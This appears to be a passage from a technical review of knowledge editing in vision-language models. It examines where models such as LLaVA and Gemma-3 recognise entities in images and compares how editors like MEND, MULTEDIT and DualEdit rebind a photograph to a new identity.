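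To find the cause, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching on three LLaVA-style models and on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added noise to the entity's name for the text-only models and to the visual tokens for the vision-language models. In every text-only model, early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the final position mattered. When given a picture, Gemma and Qwen used the same two places, while the LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the final position.

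Linear probes gave a matching result. In the LLaVA models, probes could not reliably classify images until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well from the first layer onwards. The probes sorted images into 50 categories from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so they did not test whether a model can tell Webb from Cotten.

The probes also use vectors averaged over the words of the question rather than the vectors at the image positions. A late rise in LLaVA might therefore mean that the model recognises the object late, or that it does so early but passes the result to the question late. This distinction matters for an edit to the projector or the first few language layers, but not for an edit to the last three layers.

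### How much of the gap patching recovers

If the LLaVA models fail because they bypass the early MLPs, supplying the missing MLP outputs should help. For each model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that LLaVA got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They ran the text-only model with the entity's name, saved its early MLP outputs at the name, and copied them into LLaVA while it processed the image. On average, LLaVA then answered 35% of the questions correctly.

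This evidence is causal and better than the probes, but 35% is probably an overestimate. LLaVA's input has no position for the entity's name, so the method used the position where the inserted outputs most favoured the text-only model's answer, which was the correct answer to these questions. The figure also comes from the best-performing range of layers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, so perhaps half the benefit came from supplying facts about the entity, regardless of position.

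Back-patching, which uses only LLaVA's own vectors, recovered 13%. Similarly, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that copying visual vectors from later layers into earlier ones closed 32% of the accuracy gap between picture and text prompts across a range of tasks, but did little for factual recall. If late recognition were the only problem, copying the later vectors into earlier layers should have helped more.

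The reasoning experiment in the table tests a simpler remedy, prompting the model to describe the picture, identify the entity and then answer. Once the model has written the name, later tokens can use it like any other word in the input. The gap closed for both Pixtral models and GPT-4o, and shrank by more than half for LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, partly because its answers became less well organised.

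Written reasoning could also hide an unfaithful edit. If an edit has only changed the name the model gives Webb, the model still answers "Joe Friday" when asked directly for the man's best-known role. If it is asked to identify him first, it writes "Joseph Cotten" and may then use that name to answer "Holly Martins". A portability test that allowed written reasoning could therefore count this edit as a success.

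### Why the two accounts of LLaVA disagree

Basu and colleagues found that LLaVA's early MLPs matter a great deal, but Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA hardly uses them. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this difference. Li, Ye and colleagues traced LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat by adding noise to the image itself, using 500 photographs and questions about whether a given object was present. The strongest effects at the final position came from attention in the middle layers, and attention to the object rose sharply at around layer 15.

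| Study | What changes between runs | What the question asks | Where the effect appears in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Words that refer to the picture | A fact about the entity | MLPs in layers 1–4 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Visual tokens | A fact about the entity | Middle-to-late layers, final position |
| Li and colleagues | The picture | Whether an object is present | Middle layers, final position |
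| *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* | The picture's identity | The entity's name | Image positions, until layer 20 |

The three studies that changed the visual input all point to the middle of the network or later, while the one that changed the wording points to the start. Most of this disagreement is probably due to the studies corrupting different inputs. On this reading, the model determines which entity the question refers to in layers 1 to 4 and finishes identifying that entity several layers later.

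This doesn't explain why Basu and colleagues found nothing when they added noise to the visual tokens. Their noise may have been too strong, or corrupting the question at the same time may have destroyed too much. Venhoff and colleagues adjusted the noise for each model so that it changed the answer without wrecking the output. Like Li and colleagues, they left the question intact. Running both corruptions on the same model and questions would settle this, but none of these studies did.

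LLaVA's early layers may also contain more than Venhoff's probes detected. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with the vectors that a language model produces as it reads captions, and described each token by the words with the most similar vectors. The closest match for a patch of a clock tower, for example, was the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower. GPT-5 judged that 68% of visual tokens had a fitting description, on average over 15 models and all layers. For an older method, which converts each vector directly into output words, the figure was 24%. With LatentLens, most tokens matched something sensible even at the input to the language model. Its average for LLaVA-1.5-7B was around 60%.

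The visual tokens at the input most resembled text vectors from the middle of the language model, often layers 8 to 16. The image may therefore arrive in a form that text reaches only in the middle layers and that early MLPs do not normally process. This could be another reason why LLaVA bypasses its early MLPs.

The resemblance can't be the full explanation, because Krojer and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose smaller relative does use the early layers. They also did not test whether these descriptions affect the model's answers, and a token that means "clocks" is much less specific than one that means "Jack Webb".

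### Recognition before the language model

The results for Gemma and Qwen matter for editing because the binding from the photograph to Webb may be complete before the language layers begin. If the question's vectors already reveal what the picture shows after one language layer, the vision encoder and projector must have done most of the recognition, since one layer allows only a single transfer of information from the visual tokens.

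If so, the problem with late edits would apply to the whole language model. Even an edit to layer 2 would come after recognition, so an edit meant to change the binding would have to act on the vision encoder or the projector. The advice for LLaVA would differ because an edit to its early language layers could still come before recognition.

The attribution results support this conclusion better than the probes do, because the questions were about specific entities, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, and the early layers affected the answers. But the evidence covers only two newer models, and neither experiment isolated people's faces. Telling two actors apart may take more processing than telling a glacier from a banknote. A model may also start using an early estimate of what the image shows and refine it in later layers.

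Editing early in the model does not guarantee a good edit. When Nikandrou and colleagues edited the projector of Gemma-3-12B, the changes seldom carried over to other pictures of the same concept.

An early attempt to look inside the vision encoder shows some of the difficulties. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced CLIP on 100 images to test whether the most influential patches were the ones that showed the object in question. Most were not, and the correlation was only 0.06. Results were similarly weak for several vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5.

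The size of the effects also depended on the type of image corruption. In LLaVA-1.5, the largest effect of any token averaged 0.95 with one kind of noise and 0.64 with blur. The study measured where in the picture the influential patches lie, so it does not show when the encoder identifies a person. Its results suggest that an edit aimed only at the patches covering a person's face could miss much of what the model relies on.

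### Does knowing the location help with editing?

Hase and colleagues found that, in text-only models, tracing a fact to the layer that holds it was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6 of GPT-J, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a normal run, which need not help an editor find where a change would best alter the output.

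The link is also weak partly because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This can't fully explain the result, which also held for fine-tuning and for other measures of success. Hase and colleagues also tried making the editing task more like tracing, by training the model to give the right answer when noise was added to the subject's name. Tracing then explained an extra 3% of the variation in success, still far less than the choice of layer explained. These experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

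Later work mostly agrees, with one exception. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up experiments that had the same outcome on more models, and recommends choosing layers by their gradients. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing is sensitive to the prompt's wording. With different phrasings, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20.

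*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is the exception. It tested models that fill in hidden words in a text instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. These figures compare averages for groups of layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Tracing might identify a generally good region of a model to edit but not show where to edit a particular fact.

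Some developers still use tracing for that broader purpose. *Moir* (2026), a method for text-only models, edits the range of layers with the largest total tracing effect. In its measurements of Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so the range has to be chosen separately for each model.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects which layers of a vision-language model to change for each edit. The method measures how much each MLP raises the probability of the new answer and edits the ones that raise it most. The layers that promote the new answer may not be the layers that recognise the entity in the image.

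They also consider only the second half of the network, based on Li and colleagues' tracing of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, and apply the same rule to Gemma-3-4B. If Gemma-3-4B recognises pictures as early as Gemma-3-12B seems to, the rule excludes every layer where an edit might still affect the binding.

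## Experiments that restrict where an edit acts

The default edits to LLaVA-1.5 change its last few layers, and the model has probably recognised the person in the photograph before then. If editing this late causes the confusion between Webb and Cotten, the same edit in earlier layers should cause less of it. Wu and colleagues tested this by moving the edit while keeping its objective, which only requires the model to output "Joseph Cotten". Previous work had also recommended particular layers or components, but usually because edits there did well on the standard scores.

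### Earlier edits to LLaVA-1.5

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaVA at different depths and asked each edited model text-only questions such as "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" Models edited at deeper layers gave the new entity's name more often, and this confusion rose slowly over the first few layers, faster in the middle and very steeply near the end. Edits to layer 0 succeeded slightly less often, perhaps because that layer processes the input directly.

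They then compared a few locations on all the EC-Bench scores. The table gives the main results for LLaVA, in per cent.

| Edit | Edited question | Image locality | Confusion | Old binding persistence | New binding generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 38.7 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
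| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 86.8 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| MEND, projector | 70.7 | 48.1 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |

Moving fine-tuning from layer 31 to layer 5 removed about three-quarters of the confusion that the edit had added, and the edit still worked. The layer 5 edit also made the model better at answering with facts about the new entity, whereas the layer 31 edit had made it worse. These results are the best evidence that where an edit acts matters. But confusion was still 19 points higher than before the edit, and most answers about other pictures still changed.

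MEND's results are less encouraging. The earlier edit removed about half of the added confusion, but old binding persistence stayed at 92.6%, so the model would still match the man in the photograph to Joe Friday. In the toy model, this looks like a move from renaming towards a patch. The edit ties the new name more closely to the picture and does less damage to what the model knows about Webb in words, but the model still identifies the picture as Webb. The patch would have to be broad, because 97.8% of the edit carried over to other photographs of the same entity.

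Wu and colleagues call the MEND edit to layers 15 to 17 "shallow", although those layers are in the middle of LLaVA's 32 and the shallow MEND edit on MiniGPT-4 changes layers 1 to 3. They do not explain the difference or give a result for MEND in LLaVA's first few layers. Experiments that swapped one picture's vectors for another's suggest that information about a person's identity has moved out of LLaVA's image positions by about layer 20. An edit to layers 15 to 17 may therefore come too late to affect all of the recognition process, and the persistence score of 92.6% does not show what a much earlier MEND edit would do.

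### Why confusion might rise with depth

Wu and colleagues suggest that the entity representation settles at the point where the curve steepens. On their account, an edit before this point changes the image-entity binding, and an edit after it disturbs fact retrieval.

The curve could have the same shape even if no edit changed the binding and the model still took the man to be Webb. In an early layer, the photograph's content is in the visual tokens and the name "Jack Webb" is in the text tokens, and their vectors may have little in common. By the last layer, the two questions probably have similar representations, each combining Webb with a request for a name. As in the toy gradient, a fine-tuning step affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the edited one. A deep edit would then affect the text-only question about Webb because the overlap is large, while an early edit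 would have little effect on it, so confusion would rise with depth.

Measuring persistence and new binding generalization at every layer would help to separate the two explanations. For fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues report them only at layers 5 and 31 and in the projector.

The layer 5 results give a rough estimate of the share of edits that changed the binding. Persistence fell by 23.4 points, from 92.2% to 68.8%. If every "A" answer would switch after a successful rebinding, about a quarter of the edits changed the binding. Letter bias or shared answers may keep some answers from switching, which would make the true share higher. In-context editing (IKE) lowered persistence by 46.8 points, so at least that percentage of answers can switch, and the share is at most about half.

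Even that range may be too generous, because fine-tuning can lower persistence through damage alone. The edit to layer 31 lowered it by nearly 20 points while making the model worse at answering with new facts. The rise in new binding generalization at layer 5 is better evidence of some rebinding. Measured by average token probability, the rise is 10.9 points, from 32.9% to 43.8%, so it does not depend on the choice of score.

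### Results on MiniGPT-4

On MiniGPT-4, moving fine-tuning from layer 31 to layer 10 lowered confusion from 69.7% to 42.3%, compared with 31.8% before any edit. But the score on the edited question also fell, from 100.0% to 82.2%. An edit that fails cannot cause confusion, so part of the improvement comes from weaker edits.

The unedited model scores 29.4% on the edited question, so the earlier edits achieved about 75% of the deep edits' gain. If the added confusion had shrunk in the same proportion, the score would have been about 60%. Weaker edits would then explain roughly a third of the drop, and location would explain the rest.

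MEND's edits to layers 1 to 3 lowered confusion even more, from 94.2% to 42.9%, while the score on the edited question fell from 99.4% to 87.2%. The same calculation attributes only about a fifth of the drop in confusion to weaker edits. These layers are early on any account of recognition, yet persistence barely changed (73.0% before editing and 72.0% after) and new binding generalization rose by only four points. Because the persistence test works poorly on MiniGPT-4, these results are weak evidence that the old binding survived, and they don't show that early MEND edits replace it.

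One row of the MiniGPT-4 results is probably a mistake. In the main comparison, MEND and fine-tuning on the vision side have identical scores in all eight columns, including 100.0% on the edited question and 19.8% on image locality. But the appendix gives different average token probabilities for the two edits. On the edited question, the average is 81.9% for MEND and 99.9% for fine-tuning. On other pictures of the entity, it is 69.6% for MEND and 99.6% for fine-tuning. Most likely, someone copied the fine-tuning scores into MEND's row, so the accuracy of vision-side MEND on this model is unknown.

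All of these experiments used two models from 2023 and two editing methods. Nobody has published the same comparison for a model such as Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5-VL, where recognition may be complete before the language model starts.

### Edits to the vision side

Text-only questions bypass the projector and the vision encoder, so vision-side edits cannot change the confusion scores, even if they turn every photograph into noise. The unchanged scores after these edits are therefore not evidence about the binding.

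The other scores are more informative. The table shows results for vision-side fine-tuning on the four EC-Bench models, in per cent. The last two columns give the scores before and after editing.

| Model | Component | Image locality | Old binding persistence | New binding generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Projector | 18.8 | 92.2 → 51.2 | 40.4 → 54.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 19.8 | 73.0 → 65.5 | 38.1 → 39.5 |
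| Qwen-VL | Last block of the vision encoder | 4.0 | 72.6 → 35.0 | 31.7 → 32.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Vision encoder | 11.8 | 84.7 → 29.4 | 43.8 → 52.3 |

On LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2, answers about the old entity decrease and answers about the new one increase, as a rebinding should produce. On Qwen-VL, persistence drops by half but answers about the new entity do not increase, which looks more like damage to the model's processing of the image than a rebinding.

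The very low image locality on all four models suggests that the edit may also have made the model identify nearly everyone as Joseph Cotten, since every picture passes through the edited component. This would lower persistence, raise new binding generalization and leave text-only answers unchanged, as seen on LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2. Researchers could test for it by showing the edited model a photograph of a third actor and asking for that person's best-known role. An answer of "Holly Martins", Cotten's role, would support this explanation.

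MEND's training penalises changes to answers about unrelated pictures, which should discourage edits that change answers indiscriminately. When MEND edited LLaVA's projector, it preserved 48.1% of those answers but scored only 70.7% on the edited question.

Its other two results are hard to reconcile. Persistence stayed high, at 87.6%, while new binding generalization rose by 14 points. LLaVA's projector converts the picture into visual tokens independently of the question, so both tests used the same altered tokens. Those tokens hardly affected the choice between Joe Friday and Holly Martins, yet they improved the answers to open questions. Answers to open questions can get partial credit, so some of the gain could come from a change in how the model phrases them, though nobody has tested this.

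In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used the MMEdit benchmark to compare edits to a model's language and vision sides. With MEND on BLIP-2, reliability was 99.4% for edits to the language model and 65.2% for edits to the vision side. They inferred that vision is harder to edit, and the LLaVA results for MEND show almost the same gap.

The paper's own fine-tuning results do not show the same difficulty with editing vision-side components. On BLIP-2, fine-tuning the Q-Former produced the exact target answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for fine-tuning the last language layer. On MiniGPT-4, the rates were 36.3% for the vision side and 0.1% for the language side. The difficulty may therefore lie in training MEND to edit the vision-side components rather than in the components themselves.

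More recent work gives little reason to edit the vision encoder. Zhu and colleagues edited medical models with small added weights and found that including the projector along with the late language layers helped, with little extra overhead. Including the vision encoder as well brought no consistent gain and made the results less stable. However, Nikandrou and colleagues found that edits to the projector seldom carried over to other pictures of the same concept.

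### MULTEDIT and the early layers

In 2024, Basu and colleagues proposed MULTEDIT, an editor that acts on the early MLPs they had identified in LLaVA by tracing. It changes one matrix in one layer, using a formula instead of repeated gradient steps on the weights.

The method treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix at the last word of the phrase referring to the picture, such as "this building". Gradient descent then searches for a value z that, as the matrix's output at that word, makes the new answer as probable as possible. The new weights are those that minimise

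‖Wk − z‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix and λ, set to 0.01, controls the penalty for moving away from it. The exact solution is equivalent to

W = W₀ + (z − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + k·k)

For k = (1, 0, 2), the input from the earlier toy gradient, k·k = 5, so the output for k moves 5/5.01, or 99.8%, of the distance to z. The output for another input, (0, 0, 1), moves by 2/5.01, or about 40%, of that distance. The penalty limits the overall size of the change but does not protect the output for any particular question.

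Basu and colleagues tested MULTEDIT on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and reached 0.76 on reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. When they added facts about obscure landmarks, the probability was 0.83 on the edited questions and 0.79 on reworded ones. Among layers 0 to 5, editing layer 2 worked best. Edits to middle and late layers worked less well but still had a substantial effect.

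The edits correct answers well, but these results show little about recognition. The edits change facts such as a building's city, and Basu and colleagues did not ask the edited model which building the picture showed or test other facts about the building. A model could learn to answer "Seattle" for a picture of the Space Needle without linking the picture to the Space Needle.

The edit may also give many other buildings the same city. Several studies suggest that LLaVA finishes identifying the building only in the middle layers. If so, the key at layer 2 may encode little more than the words "this building". The test on unrelated questions would seldom detect this error, because its questions come from two other datasets, one of general questions about pictures and one that asks for a film by "this director". Asking the edited question about a different building would be a much better test.

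### Adapters in the middle layers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, reached a different view of where to edit LLaVA. They passed each layer's attention or MLP output directly through the matrix that converts vectors into word scores, then scored the layer by how strongly the result favoured the answer. Deep layers scored higher than shallow ones. By adding noise to one visual token at a time, they also found that the attention output in high-scoring layers depended mostly on tokens from the part of the picture the question mentioned.

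The first measurement favours deep layers partly because it can miss what early layers contribute. An early layer can affect the answer by supplying information that later layers transform, even if its own output does not yet resemble the answer. For example, recognising Webb would not raise the score for "Joe Friday" until a later layer retrieved the role.

VisEdit changes the visual tokens inside the language model without changing the model's original weights. It runs the edited picture and question through the model with the new answer appended, and saves the vectors at a chosen layer. When the model receives another picture, an adapter (a small trained module inserted into the model) uses attention to mix the saved information into that picture's visual tokens. A second module directs the change to the regions most relevant to the edited question.

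VisEdit changes the picture's representation, but this may not make the model recognize the person as Cotten. The saved vectors include those for the words "Joseph Cotten", so the adapter could instead copy the name into the visual tokens. It is unknown whether later layers would then retrieve Cotten's roles, because EC-Bench did not include VisEdit.

Gu and colleagues report a promising result from their work on whether edits carry over to logically related questions. They tested editors on FGVEdit, a benchmark with a fine-grained generality score. On BLIP-2, VisEdit scored 53.9%, compared with 12.6% for language-side fine-tuning, 8.7% for vision-side fine-tuning and 16.0% for IKE. VisEdit trains in advance on many edits, while the other three do not, so its advantage may come from that training as well as from where it edits.

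*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second adapter for the text tokens. The text adapter is at layer 16 and the visual adapter at layer 19, because edits succeeded most often at those layers in tests. A gate compares the vector at the final position with the one saved for the edit. If their cosine similarity is above a threshold, both adapters run. Otherwise, the model runs without them.

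The table shows the effect of location and of the gate when DualEdit corrects BLIP-2's answers about images, in per cent.

| Text layer | Visual layer | Gate | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | 93.5 | 63.7 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 5 | No | 96.7 | 65.7 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 10 | No | 98.0 | 81.8 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 19 | No | 98.3 | 90.5 | 72.0 |
| 30 | 30 | No | 55.0 | 88.9 | 56.3 |
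| 16 | 19 | Yes | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Edits in the middle layers score higher on these measures than edits in the earliest or latest layers. The edit at layer 30 fails, whereas MEND and fine-tuning succeed almost every time in the last layers. Part of the reason may be that MEND and fine-tuning can directly change the MLP's output at the final position, while a change to the visual tokens at layer 30 has almost no layers left in which to affect that position.

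Most of the improvement in locality comes from the choice of layers. Without the gate, image locality rises from 31.3% for the earliest pair of layers to 72.0% for layers 16 and 19. Adding the gate raises it to 99.9%. But the gate could make the edit less faithful. By the middle layers, the vector at the final position probably reflects what the question asks. "Which actor is shown in this picture?" should resemble the edited question and open the gate. "Which role is the man in this image best known for?" asks for something else, so it might leave the gate closed, and the original model would then answer "Joe Friday". The edit behaves more like a patch as the gate gets better at selecting only rewordings of one question. Shi and colleagues tested rewordings, other pictures and unrelated questions, but no related facts.

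Gu and colleagues train their editor's gate to avoid this problem. Each training example has a vector for the edit, one for a logically related question, and one for a similar but unrelated question. The loss pulls the first two together and pushes the third away. This loss on internal vectors is useful, but it determines when the edit applies rather than which entity the model then recognises. They used the method on Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B as well as on BLIP-2, so gated editing is at least not confined to models from 2023.

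### Restricting the location but not the content

All of these methods limit where a change can happen. Write S for the set of allowed changes, such as changes to one MLP or to the visual tokens at one layer. The basic problem is then

minimise −log p(y' | i, x; θ + Δ), with Δ in S

plus terms for rewordings and unrelated inputs. MULTEDIT uses this loss to find z. DualEdit trains its adapters on MMEdit's three output-based goals of reliability, generality and locality. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which describes a more recent editor for long streams of edits, also minimises the negative log-probability of the desired response. A smaller S rules out some wrong solutions, but any solution left in S is acceptable if it produces the name.

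The choice of S usually rests on outputs too, as this comparison shows.

| Work | Where it edits | Models | Measure behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | MLP in layer 2 | LLaVA-7B | Tracing, then probability of the new answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Visual tokens, middle to late layers | LLaVA-1.5 and two others | Contribution to the answer's probability and score |
| Shi and colleagues | Text tokens at layer 16, visual tokens at layer 19 | BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 | Reliability |
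| Gu and colleagues | Layers in the second half, chosen for each edit | BLIP-2, Gemma-3-4B, InternVL3.5-8B | Rise in the new answer's log-probability |
| Zhu and colleagues | Late language layers and projector | Medical models | Generality, locality and cost |
| Wu and colleagues | Early language layers | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Entity identity confusion |

For LLaVA alone, the recommended layers include 2, 5, 16 and 19. These recommendations don't directly contradict one another, because the methods change different things and the researchers wanted different results. Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off within a single method, where editing middle and late layers together favoured generality, while editing only late layers favoured locality and gave the best overall balance.

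Unlike the others, Wu and colleagues choose where to edit using a score that can distinguish renaming from other changes. But a patch also produces a low confusion score. It would be better to also use persistence and new binding generalization to choose the location, and to check answers about other people's photographs.

Choosing which layers to edit with an output-based measure can still help with related facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* compared layers chosen from gradients with layers chosen by causal tracing in text-only models. On Gemma3-12B, the gradient-based choice improved edit success by up to 19.2% and gave higher portability on every dataset. So a measure that ignores the entity representation may identify a layer where edits carry over better, even if it doesn't explain why.

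### A loss on the edited representation

*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) restricts where an edit acts and also adds a loss on the vectors at the edited layer. This method, adversarial subspace alignment, is meant to make an edit hold for different versions of the same picture and question.

The method first creates difficult variants of the input by nudging the vectors for the picture and question slightly in a direction that makes the target answer less likely. The model processes the original and the variants, of which there are four by default, and the method scales each resulting vector at the edited layer to length 1.

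The alignment loss rewards these five vectors for pointing in the same direction. It stacks them into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of five perpendicular directions. The loss is

L_align = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ) ]

where σ₁ is the largest value and τ is 4. If the five vectors are all perpendicular to one another, every singular value is 1 and the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If they are identical, σ₁ is √5, the others are 0, and the loss falls to about 1.19. The full objective adds ten times this loss to the usual terms for reliability and locality.

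The alignment loss constrains a representation, but not which entity it encodes. Five versions of Webb's photograph could all produce the same "Webb" vector, and a later layer could turn that vector into "Joseph Cotten". This edit would fully satisfy the loss but only rename Webb. The loss could even make renaming easier, because the edit could attach the new name to a single, consistent "Webb" vector.

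The method can be added to existing editors, and the gains vary widely. The table shows generality, as a percentage, on MMEdit's questions about images.

| Model and editor | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, WISE | 84.8 | 94.0 |
| BLIP-2, MEND | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| MiniGPT-4, WISE | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, MEND | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 68.8 | 70.0 |

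Only the first row shows a large improvement, and the adversarial variants contribute little to it, since a version that used only the original samples reached 92.0%. Simpler ways of aligning the vectors did worse, at 87.0% with cosine similarity and 87.7% with a distance penalty, so the exact form of the loss seems to matter.

After 100 successive edits to BLIP-2 with WISE, alignment raised generality from 34.9% to 50.9%, but image locality fell from 7.3% to 3.4%. *Beyond Binary Edits* does not test related facts or text-only questions about the old entity. The experiments therefore show that aligned vectors can help an edit keep working when the input changes slightly, but they do not establish whether the model recognises anyone differently.

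### What a constraint on the entity would require

To make the photograph of Webb encode Cotten, an editor would need a target for the representation as well as for the words. Suppose h(i; θ) is the model's vector for the photograph at a layer where it has identified the person, and P is an operation that keeps only the part of the vector encoding identity. A possible loss is

‖P( h(i; θ') − h_Cotten )‖² + ‖(I − P)( h(i; θ') − h(i; θ) )‖²

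The first term makes the identity match Cotten's, and the second keeps everything else in the picture as it was. For example, suppose the first two elements of a vector encode identity and the third encodes the colour of a jacket. If Webb's photograph gives (1, 0, 3) and a photograph of Cotten gives (0, 1, 5), the target is (0, 1, 3), which combines Cotten's identity with the jacket colour in Webb's photograph. Copying Cotten's whole vector would also change the third element to 5, which would give the wrong answer about the jacket.

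Finding P is the hard part. The probes described earlier sort pictures into 50 broad categories, which is much easier than telling two actors apart. The swapping experiments replaced all of a picture's vectors, so they did not separate identity from clothing or background. A convincing test would swap only the P part between two photographs. The model's answers about the person's name, role and birthplace should then change together, while its answer about the jacket should stay the same.

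The target h_Cotten could be the average of the model's representations of photographs it already recognises as Cotten. VLKEB's knowledge graph includes pictures of its entities, so it may supply these photographs. If the model cannot recognise Cotten in any photograph, there is no such representation to copy. Using the vector for the words "Joseph Cotten" instead would be risky in LLaVA, because pictures and names seem to reach comparable forms at different layers.

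The edit would also have to preserve the model's other knowledge. One way is to change only the components before the chosen layer and freeze everything after it. If the later layers use the P part to look up facts, they should then answer "Holly Martins" without any training on that question. Answers about photographs of other people would still need protection wherever the edit was made. Answers to text-only questions would need it too if the edit changed early language layers, since names also pass through those layers.

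Training against P could also fail in the same way as training against words. The editor might find a vector that matches Cotten's under P but affects later layers differently. Researchers would have to check the result on relational questions held out of training. The nearest experiment so far is Zhang and colleagues' LTI method for text-only models, which matched the representation of an edited subject. This helped little without an output term, so a constraint on the entity would probably have to supplement the output loss.
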